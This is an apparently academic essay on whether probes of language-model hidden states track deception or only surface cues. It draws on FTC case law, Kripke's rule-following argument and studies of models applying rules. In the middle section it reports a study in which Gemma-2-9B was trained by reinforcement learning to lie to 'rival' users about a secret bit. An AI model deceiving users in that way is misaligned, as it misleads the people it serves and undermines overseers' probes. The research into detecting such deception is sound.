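International Harvester made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors after 1939. If the fuel cap came off while the engine was hot or running, gasoline could shoot out of the tank and catch fire. The company knew about the hazard by the late 1950s but did not warn customers effectively until 1980. At least one person died and eleven others were burned. An administrative law judge found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. The FTC's commissioners upheld only the finding of unfairness (*In the Matter of International Harvester Company*, 1984).

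The commissioners agreed that omissions can deceive. A seller deceives by telling half the truth, as when advertisements for the tonic Geritol said that it relieved tiredness but not that most tiredness has causes the tonic cannot treat. The seller in the earlier example who mentions the garage inspection but not its result would also deceive. Silence can also imply something false, because offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for use. But the commissioners concluded that the tractors were reasonably fit, because the twelve known accidents with injuries involved less than 0.001% of them over more than 40 years.

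The remaining category is what the opinion calls a pure omission, where the seller says nothing about a subject and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Consumers can be wrong about almost anything, and some may care even about a canning company's policy on trade with Chile. If failing to correct any mistaken belief counted as deception, advertisers would have to bury their messages in disclaimers.

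To judge unfairness, the Commission had to weigh costs and benefits. The injuries were rare but very serious. The eventual warning programme, which included letters to about 630,000 customers, cost roughly $2.8 million, and the commissioners considered this small compared with the harm a warning could have prevented. It was less clear whether farmers could have avoided the injuries, because the manuals told them not to open the cap on a hot or running engine. The Commission concluded that farmers knew the precaution but not the danger behind it. One farmer testified that he regularly loosened the cap to stop it hissing.

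In the opinion, the Commission also rejects a dissenter's objection that accident rates measure past injury instead of risk. It acknowledges that it found deception on broadly similar facts in the 1950s and 1960s, for example when a toy could break and injure a child's eye, and suggests that it would now bring those cases as unfairness. The boundary between the two standards therefore partly reflects a choice about procedure, because the Commission can charge deception without fully weighing costs and benefits. A researcher who treats "deceptive" and "unfair" as two natural categories, each represented separately in a model's hidden states, should expect some difficulty at this boundary.

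### How a decision-maker reaches a verdict

Breaking a standard into elements lets a tribunal say exactly where a charge fails. The deception charge against Harvester failed because the company had made no misleading representation, even by implication. Some elements require the Commission to weigh costs against injuries, which it does without assigning an exact dollar value to a life. It says only that it would not impose millions of dollars in costs to prevent a bruised elbow.

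Earlier cases help courts judge conduct that the elements alone do not settle. The Seventh Circuit compared Kraft, which advertised cheese, to Zauderer, a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but did not mention that they would still owe costs. The advertisements shared very little vocabulary, but in both an omitted fact gave true words a false implication. The FTC notes that food advertisers can check their claims against a growing body of precedent.

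Stating reasons opens this process to criticism. Sawchak (2012) describes how North Carolina courts used a list of adjectives to decide whether conduct was unfair, but usually could not explain why the adjectives did or did not fit. This made the outcomes unpredictable. Sawchak proposes borrowing a more specific question from the federal test, whether the victim could reasonably have avoided the injury.

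Over time, parts of a standard become more like rules, a tendency Schauer calls rulification. The Commission now presumes that express claims are material, and it presumes the same of many claims about health, safety or cost. J. Howard Beales wrote, in a passage that an FTC commissioner quoted in a 2015 dissent, that each of the agency's policy statements narrowed its discretion. Some findings have become actual rules. The D.C. Circuit (1985) reviewed one that restricted wage assignments, which let a lender collect a debtor's wages from an employer without first going to court. Deception itself may be the largest example, since the *International Harvester* opinion describes it as a well-established and streamlined subset of unfairness.

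### Deception in law and in AI research

Section 5 does not require proof that a seller intended to deceive or, under Kraft, that any sentence was false. AI researchers usually define deception by what the speaker believes or is trying to achieve, which is why Smith and colleagues find realistic cases hard to label.

Each definition covers cases that the other leaves out. Suppose a car dealer's database wrongly lists a car's brakes as new, and the dealer's chatbot repeats this to a customer. A researcher would call the chatbot's claim an honest mistake, but it is false and material, so it could count as deceptive under Section 5. Conversely, a chatbot that flatters a user about a poem may be lying in the researcher's sense, but the Commission would have no case if the lie did not affect anyone's choices about a product.

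The law also treats an objective claim as implying that the advertiser has some basis for it, so making the claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. A chatbot's confident guess might be deceptive under this rule, though few researchers would call it a lie.

Intent still matters in law as evidence. The Commission presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant consumers to adopt it, and that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. But the legal question is mainly about the audience, while a probe for lying is meant to detect something about the speaker. A model could represent either one without the other. Anyone claiming that a model tracks deception therefore has to specify which definition the labels follow. A detector built for one definition is not faulty just because it disagrees with labels based on the other.

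### Six tests

How tribunals apply these standards suggests six tests for a model or a probe. The tests work with either definition of deception, as long as the labels apply it consistently. In the seller prompts, the cue is the contradiction between "worn" and "new".

- (a) The standard is met without the cue, as in the Kraft and Anacin cases. A seller who bought the car yesterday and knows that its brakes are worn might say, truthfully, "I've never had any trouble with the brakes."
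- (b) The cue is present and the standard is not met, as with harmless puffery or the acceptable fine print in the Litton case. A seller might say that the brakes are new and then immediately correct himself, explaining that he was thinking of another car and that these are worn.
- (c) Context changes the verdict on the same words. "The pads measure two millimetres" tells a mechanic that the brakes need replacing soon. As the whole answer to a first-time buyer who asks whether the brakes are good, it could easily mislead.
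- (d) One consideration offsets another. If the worst that Harvester's tractors could do was bruise an elbow, a $2.8 million warning programme would no longer be worth its cost, and staying silent would not be unfair. Deception allows no such defence, so adding a benefit to consumers should change a verdict about unfairness and leave a verdict about deception alone.
- (e) A new kind of conduct is recognised, as in *Keppel*. A used-car website might hide fault reports only from visitors whose browsing suggests that they know little about cars.
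- (f) Contested cases get graded or divided verdicts. The law judge thought that Kraft's class-picture ads implied superiority over imitation slices, and the commissioners disagreed. A detector that is as certain about that claim as about an outright lie is missing something that careful judges noticed.

Tests (a) and (b) are the most direct, because they separate the cue from the standard in cases where the verdict can still be clear. Test (c) rules out any proxy that depends only on the seller's words, but the context may contain its own cue. A model could pass by learning that statements to experts are always fine, so the test also needs statements that would mislead an expert. For test (e), a researcher can ensure that the conduct is new to a probe, but can hardly be sure that it is new to a model trained on much of the internet. An unreliable proxy will also give middling scores, so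 passing test (f) is weak evidence unless the detector is confident and correct in clear cases.

### Judges disagree and take shortcuts too

These tests may seem to set a higher standard for models than for judges. *Unfair Methods of Competition* quotes critics who predicted "as many different rules of reasonableness as cases, courts, and juries" after two Supreme Court decisions in 1911 brought reasonableness into antitrust law. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) collects more recent complaints that judges mistake their own intuitions for those of ordinary people. One example is a contract case in which a student tried to claim a fighter jet advertised in a Pepsi commercial for 7,000,000 Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial for an offer, but did not test how the teenagers it targeted had understood it. Arbel also cites research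 on cases that judges ended by ruling that no reasonable jury could find for one side, and in which juries later found for that side.

Kraft similarly argued that the commissioners had no special insight into how consumers read advertisements, and that they were predisposed to find the implied claims because the complaint had already identified them. Researchers who label examples could be biased in the same way if they know which hypothesis the examples are meant to support. The Seventh Circuit replied that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the Commission can rely on its own reading when a claim is reasonably clear. But the court found compelling policy reasons to rely on outside evidence, such as consumer surveys.

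The objection is weaker for clear cases than for contested ones. The law judge and the commissioners considered two claims in two sets of Kraft advertisements and agreed on three of the four findings. They disagreed only about the claim of superiority over imitation slices in the class-picture ads, which never mentioned imitation slices. Tests (a) and (b) can be run without cases like that one.

A judge can also set aside a shortcut when it fails. The Commission presumes that a health claim is material, but it will consider evidence that consumers don't care about the claim. A judge may still decide on a hunch and find reasons afterwards, and readers can't rule that out from the opinion alone. Comparing the judge's later decisions with the stated reasons is a better check, and researchers can check a model's explanations in the same way.

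For contested cases, the objection should change how researchers label their data. The Commission's finding binds Kraft because the law gives the Commission authority that someone labelling examples lacks. Asking many readers is better than relying on one, but a majority vote can produce the wrong label. Suppose that 25 out of 100 reasonable buyers come away from a sales pitch believing that worn brakes are sound. Although most buyers were not misled, the Commission could still find the pitch deceptive, because a significant minority is enough and it does not require proof of any threshold number. Recording the 25% would preserve information that a single label discards and supply the graded verdicts that test (f) needs.

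## Why templated inputs alone cannot separate a standard from its cues

Careful labelling does not help if the cue and the verdict always occur together. Suppose one researcher labels the 400 seller prompts for deception, and another labels them for a clash between "worn" and "new". Their labels will be identical, so if they fit probes in the same way, they will get the same probe.

### One probe under two names

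Researchers often fit a probe by choosing the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

Σᵢ loss(*w·h*ᵢ + *b*, *y*ᵢ) + λ|*w*|²

Here *h*ᵢ is the hidden state for prompt *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. The loss is large when the score disagrees with the label, and the last term discourages large weights. Nothing in this expression depends on what the researcher takes the label to mean, so if the two sets of labels agree on every training prompt, both researchers minimise the same function and get the same *w* and *b*. Their accuracy and AUROC on held-back prompts will also match, as long as the labels agree there.

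The fit still has to settle on some direction, and a simplified case shows what decides it. Let *V* be +1 for a deceptive prompt and −1 for an honest one, and let *C* be +1 if the prompt contains the clash and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the model records *V* along one direction with strength *v*, records *C* along a perpendicular direction with strength *c*, and records nothing else. The penalty favours putting weight on each direction in proportion to its strength, so with equal numbers of deceptive and honest prompts the score is proportional to

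*v*²*V* + *c*²*C*

If the clash moves the hidden state twice as far as the judgment of deception does (*v* = 1, *c* = 2), deceptive template prompts score 5 and honest ones −5. But a deceptive prompt without the clash scores 1 − 4 = −3, and an honest prompt with the clash scores 3. The probe misclassifies both, even though the model has recorded the right verdict each time. It follows whichever property the model records more strongly, even if the researcher calls it a deception probe.

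Now suppose the researcher adds 20 prompts in which the cue does not match the verdict. In ten of them, a seller deceives without a clash, and in the other ten, a seller produces the clash without deceiving anyone. A perfect deception detector and a pure clash detector both score 100% on the original 400 prompts. On all 420, the deception detector still scores 100%, while the clash detector scores 400/420, or about 95%, with an AUROC of about 0.95. Anyone who saw only the clash detector's figures would probably mistake it for a good but slightly noisy deception detector.

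On the 20 new prompts alone, the clash detector ranks every honest prompt above every deceptive one. It orders none of the 100 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0. A few such prompts are enough to distinguish the two pure readings, but only if the researcher reports their results separately.

Probes for truth have had a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Even some training on other negated sentences did not restore the probes' accuracy.

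### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026), Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo studies a game in which two candidate labels agree in one situation and are opposites in another. The system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message, states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and gives a rival the opposite value. In the main version, the model answers with one of two letters, and each prompt sets anew which letter stands for which value, so the value is kept separate from the letter the model is about to produce.

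With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. The two labels are perfectly aliased, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be measuring either. With a rival, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, and ties count as half either way. On rival trials, therefore,

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

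A probe that scores 0.2 for truth must score 0.8 for the prescribed answer. This relationship follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu found that it held to within rounding error in all 751 combinations of experiment and layer checked, which confirms only that the code works.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for telling allies the truth and rivals falsehoods. By the end of training, it answered falsely on every rival trial evaluated. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. The true bit could still be read from the same hidden states, although the low score might suggest that the model had learned to hide it or had stopped representing it. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000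 in all three runs. The ally-fitted probe was ranking rival trials almost exactly as a prescribed-answer probe would.

Two other models instead learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. One of them started from the same Llama model as a reliable deceiver whose probe scored 0.056, and the two training runs differed only in step size and batch size. In both cases the ally trials were compatible with either reading, so a researcher with only those trials could not have predicted which reading would hold for rivals.

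Refitting a probe for each prompt wording causes a related problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. The low scores could be mistaken for evidence that some wordings had inverted the model's representation of truth, but a single probe, fitted under one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials, so validation on ally trials gave no basis for choosing between them.

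Freezing the probe isn't always better, though. In a harder version of the game, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On that version, a frozen probe from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The positive result is limited because the prompt states the bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may only be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In the queue version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is some evidence that probes can also recover a bit the model has inferred, but no model deceived reliably in that version. The mixed-fitted probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), including labelled rival trials, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

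The study also doesn't show that the model uses the bit the probe recovers. Pushing hidden states along the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 in 1,000 of the main model's answers truthful. A large push had more effect on another model, but that could have been a general push towards one answer. Still, a score near zero on rival trials does not by itself show that the information about truth has gone. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the low scores other researchers have reported for deception probes.

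### When the labels mostly agree

Aliasing is often partial. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied", for example, differ whenever the model disobeys. If a dataset contains each instruction equally often, the labels agree at the rate

γ = ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ]

where *d*ₕ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and *d*ₗ is how often it lies when told to lie. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a fully obedient Gemma model had γ = 1, while a Llama model that lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time had γ of about 0.785. Oddly, the less obedient model is more useful for finding out what a probe measures, because it provides cases where the labels disagree.

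If the labels agree at rate γ and a researcher wants at least *n* disagreements, the dataset needs about *n*/(1 − γ) cases. Getting 25 disagreements takes about 100 cases at γ = 0.75, 500 at 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. At γ = 1, no dataset is large enough. The same is true of the templates in the example, because their frames never break the link between clash and verdict. If 1% of seller prompts broke it, a larger dataset would eventually help.

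### Rival rules in philosophy

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein presents a more general form of this problem. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the answer should have been 5. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* explains that the person's past uses of "+" are compatible with either function. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person's behaviour, mind or social life determines which one they meant. Kripke offered this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", a qualification that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* emphasises.

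The sceptic's challenge is more radical than the researcher's problem. A few more sums would rule out quus, but the sceptic would reply with another function that departs from addition beyond those sums. A researcher who suspects that a probe is picking up the clash of words instead of deception only needs prompts where one occurs without the other. However, quus is an artificial rival that nobody would worry about in practice, whereas the clash is a simple pattern that a probe could plausibly pick up.

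The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* applies the problem to the contents of beliefs as well as the meanings of words. One of the main replies it examines, reductive dispositionalism, explains meaning by how a speaker is disposed to use a word. This reply is probably the closest to interpretability practice, since researchers can observe how a model responds to new prompts. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what a speaker is disposed to say doesn't settle what the speaker means.

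Theories that explain the content of thoughts by their causes face the same difficulty, which Jerry Fodor made famous as the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental state is caused by dogs, but also by foxes seen in poor light. The state could mean *dog*, in which case the fox produces an error, or *dog or fox*, in which case there is no error. Some philosophers reply that only causes operating in normal conditions count toward what the state means. A researcher who treats the template prompts as normal conditions and everything else as interference is reasoning similarly.

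The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that even in good light, a dog causes the mental state only by way of an image on the retina, so normal conditions don't explain why the state means *dog* and not *retinal image of a dog*. The same problem arises with text, because a model can detect a deceptive seller only through some pattern in the words. A hidden state's response to the clash therefore doesn't refute the claim that the state represents deception. The clash might be how the model recognises deception in these prompts, much as people recognise dogs through retinal images. Researchers need to test whether the state also responds when the evidence of deception takes another form. The encyclopedia reports no commonly agreed solution to the disjunction problem.

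### Criteria for representation

Researchers can test some philosophical criteria for representation, at least approximately. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) requires that a pattern of activity carry information about the property it represents, that the model use this information, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property.

The requirement of information can't separate deception from the clash. Harding measures information about a property *Z* in the hidden states *h* as

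*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

which is how far knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Z*. A probe that succeeds on unseen inputs shows that this quantity is fairly high. If half of the 400 prompts are deceptive and the hidden states settle which ones, the hidden states carry one bit of information about deception. They carry the same one bit about the clash.

A model can encode information without using it, so evidence that it tracks a standard must include evidence of use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover linguistic properties even from models that could not use those properties to perform their task. To test use, Harding proposes an intervention that makes probes less certain about one property while leaving their readings of all other properties roughly unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model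 was using the property. But nobody can run this test on perfectly aliased prompts, where deception and the clash always occur together. Every successful probe for deception is then also a successful probe for the clash, so an intervention cannot change the reading of one without changing the other.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, an older language model. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can alter the hidden state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether BERT's judgment improves. In the same way, if a model calls the joking seller dishonest because a hidden state misrepresents deception, correcting that state should correct the answer. If the state instead represents the clash, it is already accurate and there is nothing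 to correct. This test also needs a prompt on which the clash and the verdict differ.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider this criterion redundant for truth, because anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* objects to it partly with the example of a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one. The paper also criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, since a real representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks.

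These objections matter less here than they might seem to, because errors are useful evidence about which property a state represents, whether or not the possibility of error is part of what representation is. The map also shows the problem with templates. If every trip is on a highway, then however many succeed, you still don't know whether the map is right about the side streets.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief-like states: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence includes giving the same result for sentences with the same meaning, and uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A clash detector would probably fail on coherence because rewording can remove the clash without changing what the seller knows and says. It would probably fail on uniformity because people in other fields may deceive mostly by omission.

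More sophisticated proxies could pass tests built from templated inputs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this sentence" can be about as coherent as "this sentence is true". For deception, a comparable proxy is "most annotators would call this deceptive". It could match the standard despite rewording and changes of subject, but fail where most annotators make the same mistake, such as not noticing that a true statistic misleads people who don't know the base rate.

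Harding accepts that no experiment can control for every rival property, but recommends controlling for many because probes take little compute to train. If two properties are correlated in the model's own training data, there may be no fact about which of them it represents, which would be a deeper problem than aliasing in a researcher's prompts. The researcher's four frames alias deception with word clashes for the probe, but the two were not perfectly aliased for a model trained on much of the internet, which contains plenty of jokes and half-truths.

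### What open texture adds

So far the argument applies equally to concepts with exact definitions. These concepts have rivals too, but their definitions make it easier to find cases that expose the rivals. *Representation in large language models* describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the game tree. On games from the full tree, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which is strong evidence that it had not just memorised sequences. The researchers could run this test because the rules of Othello settle which moves are legal in every position, including those no one has played, so a computer can generate new positions and mark the answers.

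Nobody can write such a program for deception, so a researcher has to think of each rival and then of a case that separates it from the standard. After dealing with the clash, the researcher might notice that every deceptive seller also makes money, or that every deceived buyer comes to harm. Waismann's argument gives us no reason to expect the list of rivals to end, since an unforeseen kind of deception can come with cues that nobody thought to control for.

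Crossing the cues with the verdict can also require many examples. Ten yes-or-no cues and one verdict have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations. Researchers don't need all of them, only enough to stop the cues from predicting the verdict, but some combinations cannot exist. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, for instance, an advertisement that is unlikely to mislead any reasonable consumer isn't deceptive, so nobody can write a deceptive example with that feature. Before building a crossed design, a researcher therefore has to judge which features are cues and which belong to the standard, and people may disagree about that.

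Cases in the penumbra also have no agreed label. If 100 competent readers split 52 to 48 over the seller whose buyer could have asked for the garage's report, a researcher can't use that case to fit or score a probe for the correct verdict.

Dropping such cases creates a new alias. Herrmann and Levinstein note that datasets for truth have to leave out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because dataset builders need to know the answer. "True" then coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online" in the claims that remain. If researchers similarly remove every contested example of deception, "deceptive" will coincide with "blatantly deceptive". The resulting probe might measure blatancy, and so do worst on the subtle deception that developers most want to catch.

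Keeping the contested cases and labeling them by majority verdict creates a similar problem, because the label then records what most readers think. Graded labels preserve the disagreement but still measure readers' opinions. If Hart is right that deciding a penumbral case partly completes the aim of the norm, a later decision can also change what counts as correct. The Commission, for example, first treated some hidden hazards as deceptive and later treated them as unfair. A probe fitted to the earlier decisions would not reflect that change.

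### People learn from finite examples too

One reply is that the same argument would wrongly imply that nobody understands deception, since every person has learned what "deceptive" means from a limited number of cases, all of them compatible with countless rival concepts.

The argument about templates shows only that templated inputs can't separate a standard from its cues. It doesn't show that models can't track standards, and it applies to people as well. If a student had answered only 400 questions built from the same four frames, a teacher would have little idea whether the student understood deception or had spotted the pattern. We know more about most people because we have seen them handle jokes, half-truths and corrections. We also assume a good deal about them because they resemble us. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models have a different architecture from human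 brains and lack our shared evolutionary and cultural history, so we have less reason to make the same assumptions about them.

Another reply is that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Scientists always choose among hypotheses that fit the data, and nobody needs an experiment to dismiss quus. Kripke denied that simplicity explains what makes it a *fact* that someone means "plus", but it may still be reasonable evidence about which hypothesis is true. For the seller prompts, though, simplicity seems to favour the surface proxy, since a mismatch between two words is a much simpler property than deception.

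If a model handles varied cases of deception well in conversation, it is more plausible that some internal state tracks deception. But this evidence comes from outside the templates and mainly concerns the model as a whole. A particular probe could still be detecting the clash even if the model does track deception.

Ruling out specific rival explanations is still progress, even if the list of rivals never ends. *The Truth Was Never Gone* separates the true bit from the prescribed answer and from the output letter, which makes its conclusions stronger, although other rivals remain. When truth probes failed on negation, researchers looked for representations that hold across negated and compound sentences. Researchers can make similar progress on deception with datasets in which the cue doesn't predict the verdict.

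This work supports comparative claims. A researcher might show that, in certain kinds of sales conversations, a probe tracks deception rather than word clashes, mentions of money or the wording of an instruction. Someone who suspects another cue can then build a test for it. Fitting and testing a probe only on the four frames does not show even that it tracks deception rather than word clashes.

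## How models apply rules and standards in hard cases

A model's verdicts are the easiest evidence to collect about what it tracks, and evidence from inside the model has to add something to them. If a model answers the same way about the deceptive seller and the joking seller, there is little point in searching its hidden states for a judgment of deception behind those answers. If the answers differ in the right way, something in the model responds to the difference between the cases, but we don't yet know what. The cases to test are those where a norm's wording conflicts with its purpose, as with Fuller's sleeping passenger.

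### Wording against purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments on such conflicts, using 13 models. Each vignette gives a rule, the reason for it and what somebody did, and the question is whether that person broke the rule. One rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. The visitors differ as follows.

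| | Purpose violated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| Wording violated | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| Wording respected | Bare feet, very dirty | Bare feet, clean |

In this crossed design, the new shoes and the dirty bare feet separate a literalist from someone who goes only by the purpose.

The first experiment used four rules, about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Earlier research had published vignettes for these rules, which the models might have seen during training. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set after the models' training cutoffs. They gave one set or the other to 115 people and to 240 separate runs of each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

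Both wording and purpose affected the verdicts of the people and of every model. On a seven-point scale, a breach of the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old vignettes and 2.78 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected this drop, since they had tried to match the two sets. All four models also gave less weight to wording and more to purpose in the new vignettes. The change was larger in the models than in people, where it accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in ratings.

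Another experiment tested four newer and smaller models with different system prompts and with the rating scale reversed, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". The size of the effects changed, but wording and purpose still moved every model's verdicts in the expected direction. The median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that people's average verdict rises by *t* when the wording is violated and by *p* when the purpose is violated, and that nothing else matters. Over the four kinds of case, the verdicts of a pure literalist would correlate with people's at

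*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *p*²)

In an earlier experiment whose data Nunes and colleagues reuse, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering showed an effect of *t* = 0.657 for a rule's text and *p* = 0.242 for its purpose. A literalist who ignored purpose would still give answers that correlate with theirs at about 0.94. The separate effect of purpose is therefore much better evidence than the overall correlation, which cannot rule out a literalist on its own.

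Models that respond to both a rule's wording and its purpose can still weigh them very differently. In a later experiment, Claude 3 Opus judged 89% to 98% of wording-only violations to be breaches, but only 18% to 24% of purpose-only violations. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 54% to 70% and 46% to 49%.

### From sensitivity to mastery

Nunes and colleagues conclude that rote memorisation alone cannot explain these results, and that models seem to have a general competence in applying rules. The new vignettes support the first claim well, at least against the idea that models repeat published answers. They support the claim of general competence less well, because they closely resemble the old ones. For example, "No Dogs Permitted" becomes "Dogs are forbidden", a blind man's well-trained guide dog becomes a disabled man's well-behaved service dog, and a naughty pet monkey becomes a squawking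 parrot.

In the dog vignettes, the animals that defeat the rule's purpose are "unruly", "noisy", "naughty" or "squawking", and the dogs that do not are "well-trained" or "well behaved". A model could get all of these right by checking whether there is a dog and whether the animal is described unpleasantly. Exemptions for guide dogs are also so familiar that a model could have learned the guide dog case as a listed exception, without reasoning from the rule's purpose.

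Simple word matching is a less likely explanation. In the old version, the rule aims to stop interruptions by "unruly pets", and the offending dog is "unruly". In the new version, the rule aims to stop pets disturbing customers, and the dog is "noisy", so the rule's purpose and the dog's description no longer share that word. Yet purpose had more influence on the models in the new set as a whole. To separate the effect of purpose from that of unpleasant adjectives, a researcher could add an unruly dog that is sedated and sleeps through lunch, or a well-trained dog that sings on command.

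The shared shift on the new vignettes is suggestive, because it is hard to see how a model could have memorised a difference that the researchers did not notice. But nobody has identified what caused the shift. The cause could be relevant, such as purposes that seem more important, or it could be an incidental feature of the wording that affects people too. The four models were also trained on overlapping text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

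Two of the experiments tested for memorisation in a different way. People who have to answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose than people who have to wait before answering. The models answered with a single token, so telling them to hurry did not change how long they had to compute. Nunes and colleagues argue that the instruction should not affect a competent model's answers, whereas a model repeating human data should show the human pattern. The instruction had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. It changed the answers of Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, though only partly in the way people's answers change. In the newer group it affected all four models, two in the human direction and two differently, and the effects often vanished when the prompt changed.

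These results are hard to use as evidence either way. The researchers interpret ignoring the instruction as a sign of mastery and unhuman responses as evidence against memorisation, so only a close copy of the human pattern would have counted as evidence for memorisation. But a model that judged by adjectives would also ignore the time limit.

The remaining experiment varied how much intermediate text five reasoning models could generate before answering, using low, medium and high effort settings. The setting made no detectable difference for most of the models. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, a modest shift towards purpose. Nunes and colleagues take the general stability to mean that models apply rules fluently, as people do, but a model using a shallow shortcut would be equally fluent.

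Models also varied less than people. The typical standard deviation for a vignette was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models in the first experiment, even after the researchers tuned each model's randomness to match human variation. This narrower spread doesn't by itself show that a model is overconfident about contested cases, because the human figure reflects differences among 115 people, whereas running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times.

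### One question in nine wordings

Models did less well on insurance disputes. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, including whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models are reliable enough for this. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered each loss, wording the question in nine ways. Some versions only changed the order of "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the claimant was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement that the claimant was covered.

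All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model (138 scenarios, 15 models). Random answers would have produced about eight such cases, but the models were not answering at random. A model that always said "yes", or always picked option A, would find the claimant covered under five of the wordings and not covered under the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, which is the split that always giving the same response would produce.

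GPT-4 did far better than one would expect from the total. At least seven of its nine verdicts agreed in 125 scenarios, compared with about 25 expected from coin flips. With a cut-off chosen to best fit the human data, its answers to the plainest question also predicted the majority view among people 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

One of GPT-4's errors looks like reliance on a surface proxy. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint is not water. GPT-4 may have favoured it because the case closely resembles an ordinary household leak.

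Most of the models in this study had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test the claim that exposure to vast amounts of text is enough. They also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it could reason before answering, though it still did not match human judgments well. The instability is therefore a finding about older and simpler models and should not be generalized to current ones. The problem of consistent but incorrect answers may last longer than the instability.

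### How both findings can hold

Nunes and colleagues test whether wording and purpose affect a model's verdicts on average. Purushothama and colleagues test whether each individual verdict stays the same when the question changes, and a model can fail this test even if it passes the first.

Suppose a model rates the dirty boots 6, the new shoes 4.5, the dirty bare feet 3.5 and the clean feet 2, and that anything above 4 counts as a breach. Violating the wording adds 2.5 points and violating the purpose adds 1.5. If a new phrasing raises every rating by one point, both effects stay the same, but the dirty bare feet now score 4.5 and count as a breach. Cases near the threshold are the most likely to change verdict, and in law these are the cases people litigate.

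The tasks also differ. The rule vignettes state the rule's purpose, so a model only has to apply it, and Hart's indeterminacy of aim doesn't arise. The insurance questions ask how ordinary speakers would understand a term, and some wordings add a negation. A model might represent that the policy covers the loss and still mishandle "do you disagree that she is not covered?", so unstable answers don't show that the model fails to represent the underlying distinction.

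### Uniform verdicts under a standard

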